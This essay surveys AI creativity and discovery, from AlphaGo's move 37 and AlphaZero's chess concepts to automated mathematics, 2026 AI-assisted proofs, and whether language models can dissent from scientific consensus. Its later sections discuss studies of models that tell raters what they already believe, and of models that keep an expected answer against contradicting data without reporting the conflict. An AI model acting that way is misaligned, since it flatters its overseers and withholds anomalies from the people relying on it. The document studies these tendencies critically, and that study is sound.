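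The second term lets the search try moves to which the policy network assigns a low probability. If c is 5 and the search has made 10,000 tries, a move with a probability of 0.3 and 3,000 tries gets a bonus of about 0.05, and so does an untried move with a probability of only 0.0001. The search will eventually try the unlikely move, and if the results are good, Q rises and the search keeps returning to it.

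Most of AlphaGo's technology was already familiar. Pachi used the same kind of search, and Dean says the new idea was to plug the learned networks into it. So AlphaGo is another breakthrough that people made mostly by recombining existing methods.

### Move 37

On the 37th move of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone diagonally next to one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge. Go players call this a shoulder hit, and it presses the opponent's stone towards the edge. They usually play it closer to the edge, because on the fifth line it lets the opponent take a wide strip of territory. Michael Redmond, a professional commentating on the game, put the stone on the demonstration board and then moved it, apparently assuming someone had entered the move wrongly. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost to AlphaGo the year before, called the move beautiful and said it was not a human move. Lee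 took more than 12 minutes to reply and lost the game. He said afterwards that the move had convinced him AlphaGo was creative.

DeepMind's engineers estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would have played AlphaGo's move 37. Dean explains that this figure came from the policy network that imitated human players. It therefore measures how unusual the move was, not how good. The same network supplied candidate moves to the search, and AlphaGo chose the move because its search and value estimates outweighed the network's prediction of what a person would do.

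Later programs rate move 37 as good but not extraordinary. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo, a strong open-source program, would have made one exchange of moves first and then played the same move. In *what was so great about move 37*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, KataGo's main developer writes that a recent version of its policy network gives the move a probability of about 25% before any search. The developer adds that KataGo's evaluation of the game hardly changes around move 37, that other moves were about equally good, and that Lee's reply was fine. The developer considers it the same kind of move as a top professional's surprising ones, backed by better intuition.

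In the tenth-anniversary account *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) calls AlphaGo's move 37 decisive because the stone was in exactly the right place about a hundred moves later. That seems too generous, since KataGo's evaluation suggests AlphaGo would have done about as well without it. The change in the move's probability, from 1 in 10,000 in a network trained on human games to 1 in 4 in one trained on self-play, seems more informative.

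### Learning without human games

AlphaGo's self-play started from a network trained to imitate human moves. AlphaGo Zero (2017) trained without human games, and AlphaZero (2018) applied the same method to chess and the Japanese game shogi. Both started with random play and used a single network to suggest moves and predict the winner. After each game, training adjusted the network to better predict the moves that the search had chosen and the eventual winner. A better network improved the next search, which gave the network better moves to learn from. Gobet and Sala (2019), in *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*, report that AlphaGo Zero won 89–11 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Ke Jie 3–0 when he was the world's top player.

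AlphaZero is notable in chess for giving up material to gain long-term advantages. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes a position in which a grandmaster moved a bishop to the natural square e3. AlphaZero instead moved it to g5, let Black chase it away by advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated to e3. Both lines reach the same position with Black to move, except that the pawn is on h6.

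The difference matters a few moves later. Black castles, and a series of captures on d4 leaves White's queen on that square. Black then moves a knight to g4, exposing the queen to a black bishop. In AlphaZero's line, White takes the knight with a pawn, lets the bishop capture the queen, and recaptures with its own bishop.

By the usual count, White has traded a queen worth nine points for a knight and a bishop worth six together. White is still better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed, but would be losing without that pawn. Chess players knew each element of this plan, but grandmasters would rarely consider combining them because doing so breaks the rule against trading a queen for less valuable pieces.

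### What Go players learned

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examines whether Go programs changed human play more broadly than by giving people good individual moves to copy. It analyzes 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, considering only the first 60 moves of each game. For each move, KataGo estimated how far the player's chance of winning fell below what KataGo's own choice would have given. A move that fell 3 percentage points short scored 97 out of 100. A move counted as novel if it was the first in its game to produce a sequence that no earlier game in the database contained.

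The quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016–17, when the new programs appeared. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier. The table shows average quality relative to familiar moves played before the programs appeared. The figures are calculated from the study's regression, which adjusts for the player and the stage of the game.

| | Before the programs | After |
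| --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar moves | 0 | +0.60 |
| Novel moves | −0.61 | +0.50 |

Novel moves improved by about 1.1 points, nearly twice as much as familiar ones. They were still slightly worse on average, but by a much smaller margin than before.

Copying doesn't fully explain the improvement. About 40% of the players' moves matched KataGo's choice, and the other 60% improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although 99% of games had left every known sequence by move 21. Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the improvement, but there is better evidence that the programs did. According to *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024), Korean players who had no access to the programs during military service did not improve significantly, while their peers did.

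The novelty measure counts any unrecorded sequence, so it can't distinguish a new concept from a good but unfamiliar move. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) examined 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024, mainly tracking the first two moves, which largely determine the type of opening. The mix of openings changed abruptly in 2018, but the rate of change soon returned to its earlier level, and no new family of openings appeared. Young professionals such as Go Seigen and Kitani Minoru had changed opening play far more in the early 1930s. Two moves are a coarse measure, but a comparison of the first 50 moves found no new clusters either.

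Beheim calls the change "incremental rather than revolutionary". After losing in 2017, Ke Jie said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". But programs that had never seen a human game settled on largely the same families of openings as people, which suggests that centuries of human play had found much of what there was to find.

In a lecture for the tenth anniversary, Lee said that the gap between players had widened because the best ones make the best use of AI (reported in Seoul Shinmun, 2026).

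### Extracting concepts from AlphaZero

Schut and colleagues looked directly for new concepts in AlphaZero. They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that someone can teach another player to help with a task, and assumed it corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity. To find one, they compared a line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with lines it rejected. They computed the simplest direction along which the network's activity was, at every step, at least as high in the chosen line as in the rejected ones.

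This produced many candidates, which the researchers then filtered. For each concept, they looked for an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions illustrating the concept. They discarded the 97.6% of candidates that had no suitable earlier version. For the remaining concepts, they trained the earlier version on some of these positions and tested it on others. They then kept only concepts that patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce better than patterns from human games, which removed 27.1% of the rest.

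Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on 13 of the concepts. They found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles. After studying its solutions, they attempted new puzzles on the same concepts and solved 24 of 51. All four improved. One went from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12, and another only from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

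This is encouraging but weak evidence that the grandmasters learned the concepts. The study had no comparison group that practised on unrelated AlphaZero positions, so the grandmasters may only have learned to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think it is less likely with such experienced players.

The study shows more than a collection of good moves, because training on some positions helped the student program with others. It is less clear whether the study found new concepts in the ordinary sense. The queen sacrifice and a quite different plan, which gives up a pawn near White's own king, are examples of the same concept, but the researchers say it isn't obvious what the two have in common. They describe the concept as known ideas applied together in unusual circumstances. It may be closer to a new sense of when to break a rule than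 to a new chess term.

### Exploration and transformation

In Boden's scheme, AlphaGo and AlphaZero clearly showed exploratory creativity, since they found moves that the rules had always allowed. One could argue that their creativity was transformational if the conceptual space is the accepted style of professional play. Move 37 broke a convention of that style, and AlphaZero's queen sacrifice broke a principle that chess players learn as beginners. But good players already treated such principles as rules of thumb, and the main families of Go openings survived in Beheim's data.

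AlphaGo played by fixed rules, but people have changed the rules of Go. In the 1920s and 1930s, players began to experiment with giving extra points to whoever moved second, to make up for the disadvantage. This later became standard and changed strategy on both sides.

Hassabis makes a similar distinction in the anniversary essay. He calls move 37 a glimpse of AI's potential and says that true invention would mean inventing a game as deep and elegant as Go. Most new paradigms wouldn't literally meet that standard, but it correctly identifies what is missing, which is choosing the problem and the measure of success.

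### From games to science

AlphaZero learned chess through self-play, without human examples, and rediscovered and surpassed centuries of human knowledge of the game. This refutes the claim that AI systems can only recombine human work. Optimists argue that a more powerful program might do the same for physics. Extending the argument to new paradigms is harder, because self-play depends on three things that science often lacks.

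Games differ from science in two ways. First, a game has fixed rules, so the program knows every legal move, whereas nobody has a list of possible scientific concepts. Second, a program can simulate a game perfectly and play it millions of times, while experiments are slow and a simulation of nature contains only the theory that people have put into it. MuZero (2020), a successor to AlphaZero, learned Atari video games without being given the rules, which makes the first difference a little less important, but it still had games to practise on and a score to improve.

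The third requirement is that every game ends in a clear result. In science, a new framework may do worse than the old one at first, as Copernicus's did in some respects, and scientists may disagree about which measure matters. AlphaZero can accept a temporary loss, such as giving up its queen, because it has learned from millions of finished games that such positions can win. Science has far fewer examples to learn from. Dyson counted fewer than 30 scientific revolutions in 500 years, while AlphaGo's value network was trained on 30 million games. Djajadikerta adds that a winning strategy in chess is extremely complicated, whereas a winning paradigm can be very simple, so more computation may not be what is needed.

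Outside games, the method has produced useful incremental advances. Dean lists improvements of about 4% in video compression and in allocating memory on chips, and of 5–30% in areas such as chip layout and sorting routines. In each case, people chose the quantity to improve.

Formal mathematics and computer code provide the checks that games have. A proof checker can verify every step of a proof, and running a program shows whether it works and how fast. DeepMind's AlphaProof used AlphaZero's methods to find formal proofs of mathematical statements. So the argument from games carries over well to finding proofs and faster algorithms, but a proof checker cannot determine whether a statement was worth proving or a definition worth adopting.

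## New concepts and conjectures in mathematics

Besides proving statements, mathematicians make conjectures, which are statements they believe but can't yet prove, and introduce definitions, which determine what the statements are about. A proof usually answers a question mathematicians were already asking. A conjecture can direct a field's work for generations, as the Riemann hypothesis has. Of the three, a definition that others adopt comes closest to a new paradigm.

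In some number systems, a number can be factorised in more than one way. Among numbers of the form a + b√−5, where a and b are integers, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of these factors can be broken down further. In the 1840s Ernst Kummer introduced "ideal numbers" to restore unique factorisation in such systems. Richard Dedekind developed them into the modern concept of an ideal, which became central to algebraic number theory.

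### Programs that invented concepts

Lenat's 1976 program AM (Automated Mathematician) generated new concepts from about 115 elementary ones, mostly about sets, using about 250 rules of thumb for what to try next and how interesting the result was. One rule was to look at extreme cases. Once AM had the concept of a divisor, it looked at numbers with very few divisors, including those with exactly two, the primes. It later proposed that every number factorises into primes in only one way, and that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which is Goldbach's conjecture.

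Lenat had not given AM the concept of a prime, but he had made it easy to reach. AM stored each concept as a short program in LISP and created new concepts by altering existing ones. In 1984 Lenat and John Seely Brown explained that LISP is so close to mathematics that a small change to a program often produces a meaningful mathematical concept. Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna argued the same year that some of AM's rules looked tailored to particular discoveries. AM also stopped producing good ideas, because its rules were better suited to sets than to the numbers it had discovered.

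In the 1990s, Simon Colton's program HR produced a definition that other people went on to use. The definition covers numbers that are divisible by how many divisors they have, such as 12, which has six divisors. Colton called them refactorable numbers and published conjectures about them, and Joshua Zelinsky later proved part of one. However, two mathematicians had already defined the same numbers in 1990, and the concept has remained a curiosity.

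### Conjectures from data

The Ramanujan Machine, which Gal Raayoni, Ido Kaminer and colleagues described in 2021, produces only conjectures. It searches for continued fractions that equal famous constants. One of its finds was

e = 3 − 1/(4 − 2/(5 − 3/(6 − 4/(7 − …))))

The program calculates many fractions whose entries follow simple patterns and many expressions containing the constant, then looks for pairs that agree to about ten digits. Comparing a million of each gives 10¹² pairs, of which about a hundred would match by chance, so the program recalculates the matches to many more digits. Mathematicians soon proved several of the formulas. But people had fixed the form of the formulas in advance, so the program could not have proposed any other kind of result.

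In 2021 Alex Davies and colleagues at DeepMind worked with mathematicians on a less restricted search. András Juhász and Marc Lackenby suspected a connection between a knot's signature σ, a whole number that comes from algebra, and the geometry of the space around the knot. The team trained a neural network to predict the signature from geometric measurements, and it did far better than chance, so there was a connection. They then measured how much each input affected the prediction. The three with the largest effect were parts of two complex numbers, λ and μ, that describe the geometry close to the knot.

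Juhász and Lackenby combined them into a new quantity, the "natural slope", which is the real part of λ/μ. They conjectured that the signature is roughly half the slope, found counterexamples to their first version and proved a corrected one:

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) / inj(K)³

Here c is a constant, vol(K) is the volume of the space around the knot K, and inj(K) measures how narrow that space gets at its thinnest point. The network helped the mathematicians decide what to examine, but they defined the slope and stated the conjecture themselves.

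The "murmurations" of elliptic curves have had more influence. An elliptic curve is given by an equation such as y² = x³ − x, and its rank measures how plentiful its rational solutions are. For each prime p, number theorists count the solutions modulo p and record the difference between that count and p + 1. In 2022 Yang-Hui He, Kyu-Hwan Lee, Thomas Oliver and Alexey Pozdnyakov, who had been training programs to predict the rank from these differences, averaged the differences over thousands of curves of the same rank. The averages, plotted against p, rose and fell in waves that nobody had noticed before. Nina Zubrilina then proved a formula for the waves in a related family of objects, and murmurations became a research topic.

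The slides *AI Mathematician* (He, 2026) present a half-joking standard for such discoveries, the Birch Test, which grew out of a talk by the number theorist Bryan Birch. The AI should make the discovery without human help, mathematicians should be able to state it precisely, and it should be interesting enough for experts to work on. Murmurations meet the last two requirements but not the first, because a person decided to plot the averages and noticed that the waves were strange.

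### Searching for programs

Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) and its successor AlphaEvolve (2025) search for programs that construct mathematical objects. FunSearch's best-known problem is the cap set problem, which is to find the largest number of points one can choose from an n-dimensional grid with coordinates 0, 1 or 2 so that no three of them sum to zero modulo 3 in every coordinate. In two dimensions the maximum is four, for example with the points (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1).

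People write a program that builds such a set, leaving one function blank, and another that measures the result. FunSearch then repeats a loop:

1. It picks two earlier versions of the function from a database, favouring those with high scores.
2. It shows them to a language model, in order of score, and asks for a better version.
3. It runs the new version and discards it if it fails or breaks the rules.
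4. It stores the rest with their scores.

FunSearch divides its database into separate groups so that one early success doesn't take over. Every few hours it clears the worst half of the groups and restarts them from the best survivors. In eight dimensions it found a set of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496.

AlphaEvolve works on whole programs instead of a single function. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method. On more than 50 open problems, it matched the best known result in about three quarters of cases and beat it in about a fifth.

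These advances are incremental by definition, since they are measured by a score people already used. But people can learn from FunSearch's output, because it is a program and not just a list of points. In a related problem, the researchers noticed an unexpected symmetry in one of the programs, used it to narrow the search, and got a better result. As with Krenn's quantum experiments, people saw the pattern in an example the machine had produced.

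### The unit distance conjecture

The Erdős disproof of May 2026 did not depend on a score. Erdős posed the problem in 1946, according to OpenAI (2026). Morrison, in *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false*, gives the conjectured limit on the number of unit distances among n points as

n^(1 + C/log log n)

for some constant C and all large n. The fraction C/log log n shrinks towards zero, so the count could grow only slightly faster than n itself. Many mathematicians believed this, partly because Noga Alon and two colleagues had proved a similar bound in 2025 for most other ways of measuring distance. The model showed that ordinary distance behaves differently. For infinitely many n, some arrangement has at least n^(1 + δ) unit distances, where δ is a fixed positive number.

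Erdős's best arrangement was a square grid, with each point (a, b) treated as the complex number a + bi. Some primes split into two factors in this system, such as 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying one factor of 5 by one factor of 13 gives 4 + 7i or 8 − i, which lie in different directions but are both √65 from zero. With k such primes there are 2ᵏ choices of factors, or 4 × 2ᵏ with quarter turns. A typical point therefore has that many neighbours at the same distance, which can be made 1 by rescaling the grid. But each doubling requires a new, larger prime and therefore a larger grid, so the number of neighbours grows only like n^(c/log log n) for n points.

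The model replaced the complex integers with number systems in which each number has d complex coordinates, and let d grow with n. In a suitable system, a single small prime splits into about 2d factors instead of two, which gives about d choices at once. There are then about Aᵈ points, and each has at least Bᵈ neighbours, for fixed A and B greater than 1. The number of neighbours per point is therefore at least a fixed power of n, with exponent about log B / log A. If A were 1,000 and B were 2, the exponent would be about 0.1. Keeping only one of the d coordinates puts the points back in the plane, and the distances of 1 stay equal to 1.

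For A and B to stay fixed, there must be infinitely many such systems whose numbers don't get sparser too quickly as d grows. In 1964, Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich had supplied the tool for proving this.

Each main ingredient was at least sixty years old, and the new step was to let the number system grow with the number of points. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan called the result a conceptual advance even though its ideas came from the literature. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* quotes the Fields Medalist Tim Gowers as pointing out that the model "made use of some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans". In Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026), Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto calls it the first result an AI produced autonomously that was exciting in itself.

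Mullainathan's description seems fair. In Boden's terms, the disproof combines existing ideas, though unusually distant ones, and it overturned a belief that had led people to try to prove the conjecture. It introduced no new definition. Morrison notes that the same arrangements also refute a stronger conjecture from 1997 about points with many neighbours at equal distances.

### The Riemann hypothesis

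The Riemann zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … for s greater than 1, and it extends to complex numbers. It is zero at infinitely many points that matter for the distribution of primes. In 1859, Riemann suggested that all of these points have real part 1/2, which is now called the Riemann hypothesis. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis that he had found with Claude.

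*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into a hard estimate and two well-understood steps that follow from it. The estimate concerns a sum over primes and their powers,

G(y) = Σ Λ(n)(y/n − 1) − y log y + (1 + γ)y

where n runs up to y, Λ(n) is log p if n is a power of the prime p and 0 otherwise, and γ is about 0.577. G measures how far the primes stray from their expected distribution. A zero with real part β makes such sums fluctuate by about y^β. The proof shows that certain combinations of them never rise above about y^(1/2), give or take an arbitrarily small change in the exponent, over long ranges of y. That rules out zeros with real part above 1/2. The zeros are symmetric about 1/2, so there are none below it either.

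### What Alpöge and Claude contributed

The hard estimate derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov devised in 1969 for a simpler version of the hypothesis, which concerns the number N of points on a curve over a finite number system. He constructed a polynomial-like function with a zero repeated M times at each point. A function of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats, so NM ≤ D and N ≤ D/M. Detecting repeated zeros requires something like differentiation, and there is no obvious way to differentiate whole numbers.

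The new proof gets around this with theta lifts, a standard way to carry a highly symmetrical function from one group of symmetries to another. It uses a chain of lifts, each of which replaces one repetition of a zero. For primes up to X, the chain has about √X lifts, or about a thousand for primes up to a million.

*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) credits Claude with the decisive idea of using a chain of theta lifts. Alpöge's note, quoted at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), is more specific. According to the note, Alpöge was combining two ideas from a simpler problem and guided Claude to the right analogy. Ideas from that problem "led us" to chains of theta lifts, and Claude suggested the length. After that, Alpöge writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

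The work took about six weeks, and its timeline starts with a related argument that OpenAI released on October 6. According to Quanta Magazine, this proof seems to have needed its human guide's expertise, unlike other recent AI results. The only detailed account of who did what comes from Alpöge, who works for the company that makes Claude. In it, Alpöge credits Claude generously but still attributes the opening strategy to a person.

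### The check in Lean

Alpöge published no written proof, only 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step. The next day volunteers certified it, on four grounds that the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out:

- The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and experts had vetted it.
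- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is Mathlib's statement.
- Several independently written checkers accepted the proof.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one of these checkers took less than 28 minutes. No other science can test a major claim so quickly or with such certainty.

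### Whether the proof contains a new concept

Mathematicians agree that the proof uses a huge amount of existing theory. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) collects several reactions. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio thought the proof drew on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. At first look, Terence Tao saw in it much of the Langlands program (conjectures and theorems linking number theory with symmetry) and arithmetic geometry.

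There is less agreement on what is new, mainly because hardly anyone understands the argument yet. The Lean and Mathlib communities refer to the proof's "new ideas" but leave others to explain them. One expert told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's sketch read as if an insane person had written it, and that "the only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization". Maier wrote on November 23 that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from end to end.

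Explanations of the proof are starting to appear. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a 265-page guide written with three AI systems, reduces the hard estimate to thirteen hypotheses but does not prove them. By November 25 there was a 76,000-line Lean proof, less than 1/200 the length of the original. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation but also leaves out the crucial arithmetic bound.

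The best candidate for a new concept is the use of a chain of lifts in place of repeated zeros. It combines two known techniques, but it also gives number theorists a workable meaning for "zero many times over" among whole numbers, which they lacked. If they turn it into a definition and use it on other problems, it will deserve comparison with Kummer's ideal numbers, but two weeks is too short to tell whether they will.

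Testimony for a new idea is clearer in the case of an earlier paper on the zeta function, which lists Claude as its author. The paper credits Jarred Sumner with posing the problem and guiding the investigation, and Claude with the argument. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea, which this new result seems to provide".

### Navier–Stokes

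The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the Millennium Prize problem asks whether a smooth flow can break down, with some quantity becoming infinite in finite time. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution in which the flow does break down. De Toffoli and Duede (2026) report in *After Math* that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster compared the moment to Deep Blue's defeat of Garry Kasparov at chess.

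OpenAI's announcement came with a Lean proof and a written proof, but Torres reports that Alexander Bastounis and two colleagues have shown that the two do not correspond. The theorem therefore rests on the Lean proof, which does not verify the written one. On November 20, Alpöge and Buckmaster released a further argument, made with heavy use of AI, for breakdown without any outside force acting on the fluid. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks it as less "digested" than their companion result for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. The Euler result has a readable proof and a Lean version, while the Navier–Stokes argument is readable but incomplete.

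People developed the technique behind some of this work. In September, Alpöge and Buckmaster had shown that several fluid equations, including Euler's, can break down under a smooth outside force. Tao (2026) explains that they extended an approach by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, which adds smaller and smaller ripples to a flow. The existing flow amplifies each ripple enormously until that ripple takes over and amplifies the next. The earlier work needed a rougher force. The September result was an important advance within an existing programme.

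Five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) warned that an AI solution might spoil the problem for mathematicians. Engineers can already simulate fluids well, so the answer has little practical use. The problem was valuable mostly for the methods people would have to invent to solve it. An AI that supplies the answer without a usable method would leave mathematicians with fewer new ideas than they had hoped for.

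### Scoring a definition

A definition, unlike a proof, can't be invalid. The proof assistant Lean would accept a name for primes whose digits add up to 10 as readily as it accepts the definition of a prime, although the first has little use. A definition is good if it leads to theorems, shortens proofs or connects subjects, and most of this happens after someone has introduced it.

A program could partly measure the value of a new definition by how much it shortens known proofs, and the compression of the Riemann proof suggests they could be shortened considerably. But this measure favours definitions that tidy up existing results over those that open new questions.

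*Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025), by George Tsoukalas, Swarat Chaudhuri and three colleagues, introduces FERMAT, an environment in which a program starts from a few basic concepts and can define new ones, make conjectures and attempt proofs. A scoring function rates how interesting the concepts are, and the program uses the scores to choose which to develop. Lenat wrote such rules by hand for AM, whereas here a language model writes the scoring functions and improves them in a loop like FunSearch's, also collecting useful pieces of code for reuse. The learned functions did better than hand-written ones in elementary number theory and in the theory of finite fields.

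The system judges a scoring function by how many concepts from a list of established ones the program rediscovers using it. The system can therefore learn what mathematicians have found fruitful, and this may carry over to new areas. But a scoring function would get no credit for leading the program to a concept like Kummer's ideal numbers, which changed what counted as a factor, unless that concept was on the list.

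## Whether language models can dissent from scientific consensus

A program that learns what is interesting from a list of established concepts will tend to favour ideas that mathematicians already like. In *The Einstein AI model* (2025), Wolf made a broader version of this complaint about language models. He was a straight-A student who could predict exam questions, but he became a mediocre researcher, partly because he found it hard to question what he had learned. He thinks AI companies are building "very obedient students", whereas a scientific revolution needs someone who asks whether everyone is wrong.

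The worry behind the essay is that a language model will side with the orthodox view even when that view is wrong. Developers train the model to predict what people usually write, then reward it for answers that people and automatic graders approve of. When a new paradigm first appears, few texts support it and most experts reject it, so this training would favor the orthodox view.

Wolf's examples mix two abilities, rejecting a consensus and finding a new use for something known. Copernicus denied something that astronomers believed. Wolf also cites CRISPR, a bacterial immune system that Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier turned into a gene-editing tool. Nobody had to give up a belief about bacteria to accept it. Finding a new use for something known is a kind of recombination, which models already do fairly well. Dissent is harder because the model has to reject an answer that most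 of its training text supports.

Wolf proposes testing whether models can challenge their own training data, take bold counterfactual approaches, generalise from tiny hints, and ask unexpected questions that open new lines of research. Ideally, the test would use a recent discovery that the model can't know about. He also wrote that models had not yet produced new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts, but the disproof of Erdős's conjecture has since made that claim out of date. The disproof was also dissent, since many mathematicians believed the conjecture. But a proof settled the matter, and claims about nature can rarely be proved.

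### Available but not volunteered

Learning to predict text does not erase minority views. If 5% of the documents on some question support an unorthodox answer, a perfect predictor gives that answer a probability of 5%. Someone who asks 20 times has a 64% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰). But developers often make a model favour its more probable outputs. One common setting in effect squares the probabilities and rescales them, which would cut 5% to about 0.3%. A model that always gives its most probable answer would never give the unorthodox one.

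In 2025 Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor involving time, 50 times each, and reported that the answers formed just two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". They called this an "Artificial Hivemind". Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 newer models and found one dominant metaphor and many rarer ones. The river appeared in 80.5% of 750 responses, and 26 of the 36 rarer metaphors appeared only when a model listed several. Changing the prompt also made the answers more varied.

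Metaphors are very different from science, and neither group asked people the same question, so nobody knows whether the models were more uniform than people. *MillStone* (2025) found that nine models agreed almost unanimously on 26 contested policy issues, about a quarter of the total, but were often divided on the others.

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a more relevant test in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*. They gave 26 models the background and the puzzle from recent preprints, but not the preprints' hypotheses, and asked the models to propose their own. Ordinary chat models produced similar ideas. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, produced ideas that differed more from one another and from people's.

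Yet every model proposed null hypotheses, which claim no effect or relationship, less often than the scientists did. This matters because a dissenter often has to deny a link that others accept. Bao and colleagues think this is probably because scientists rarely publish null results, so the training text contains few of them.

### What the rewards favour

Bao's group also had 6,749 scientists rate hypotheses that the models had derived from the scientists' own papers. The scientists were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own, and they gave a hypothesis's probability of being true about two and a half times as much weight as its novelty. A model trained to maximise such ratings would probably learn to propose what the raters already thought. Kuhn described a similar reluctance among scientists facing a new paradigm, so this bias comes from people.

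A model can also learn to recognise novelty from ratings. Bao's group trained a small model on the scientists' separate ratings of novelty, feasibility and probability, and in biology it picked, 69% of the time, the idea that a scientist had rated more novel. A developer could reward novelty for its own sake, though this would also reward novel nonsense.

*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested three open models with users who doubted the science of climate change, vaccines or evolution, and found that the models did not shift towards false balance, as they easily could have if they simply sought the user's approval. This is good behaviour, since the consensus on these questions is well supported, but it suggests that a user with a justified doubt might also have trouble getting the models to consider it fairly.

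A narrow reward can discourage dissent even when it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) gives the example of a system rewarded for agreement between its simulations and experiments. The system might discard a material that performs much worse than predicted, even though that material could have shown what was wrong with the simulation. Training on problems with checkable answers instead protects dissent, because a valid proof is rewarded whatever experts believe. Rewards are therefore most worrying where answers can't be checked, as is often the case when paradigms compete.

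### The theories that lost

The written record also contains theories that scientists rejected. Mabrok (2026), in *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, compares science to gradient descent, which trains a neural network through many small steps that each reduce its error. In this comparison, a scientific framework also has an error score, which includes what it fails to predict, how hard it is to calculate with and how much it obscures. Small steps eventually reach a framework where no minor change lowers the score, even if a very different framework would score much lower. Mabrok thinks science is stuck at such points, partly because of which problems people happened to solve first. The comparison is only an analogy, since nobody can calculate the score.

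Mabrok argues that AI trained on the scientific record need not stay within the current consensus, because the record also describes abandoned alternatives and unsolved problems, and because a machine has no career, funding or doctoral training to protect. For example, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed a theory of wing lift in 1894. The Cambridge establishment dismissed it, partly because he was an outsider, and the British eventually accepted a German version. More recently, the researcher Taha used a neglected principle of mechanics to build a new theory of lift that the pioneers already had the tools to find. Mabrok suggests that AI could search systematically for such matches between forgotten methods and open problems.

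Mabrok's argument is plausible, but Mabrok offers no experiment to support it. Failed work that scientists never published is missing from the record, and much of what the record contains about losing theories explains why they lost. A model has no career, but it can still inherit beliefs that scientists' careers helped to entrench. Mabrok concedes that AI could strengthen current frameworks by making them more productive.

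### Evidence against the expected answer

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested whether models follow data that contradict what they have learned. They took 18 questions about gene activity in single cells, each with a data file that supported the accepted answer, and edited the files to support a different answer. Three Claude models followed the altered data in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%.

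For the ten questions about particular genes, Zhang and Li then replaced the gene names with meaningless codes. This removed most of what the models could recall, and their accuracy without any data fell from 87% to 27%. The share of runs that followed the altered data rose from 58% to 93%. The models could evidently analyse the data, but familiarity with the genes seems to have made them less likely to follow it.

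Keeping the accepted answer is sometimes right. If one dataset contradicts decades of biology, the dataset is probably at fault, and a good scientist would say so. But most of the runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict, and failing to report an anomaly is worse for science than reporting it and not believing it.

The grading made this worse because the benchmark used a fixed answer key. A run that followed the altered data scored below one that ignored them nearly nine times in ten. Language models acting as judges also gave lower scores to runs that followed the data. When Zhang and Li told the judges to grade the use of evidence instead, those runs usually scored higher.

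Zeevi, Jensen and Strome (2026), in *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation*, kept the logic of the evidence the same and varied only how well it fitted expectations. In their puzzles, some of 12 laboratories had recorded every result backwards, and the model had to identify them by comparing experiments that two laboratories had both run. The best solution satisfied 23 of 24 constraints and its closest rival satisfied 22, but in some versions the rival fitted expected biology better.

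| | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constraints stated as bare logic | 96% | 90% |
| Reports in prose, biology neutral | 79% | 77% |
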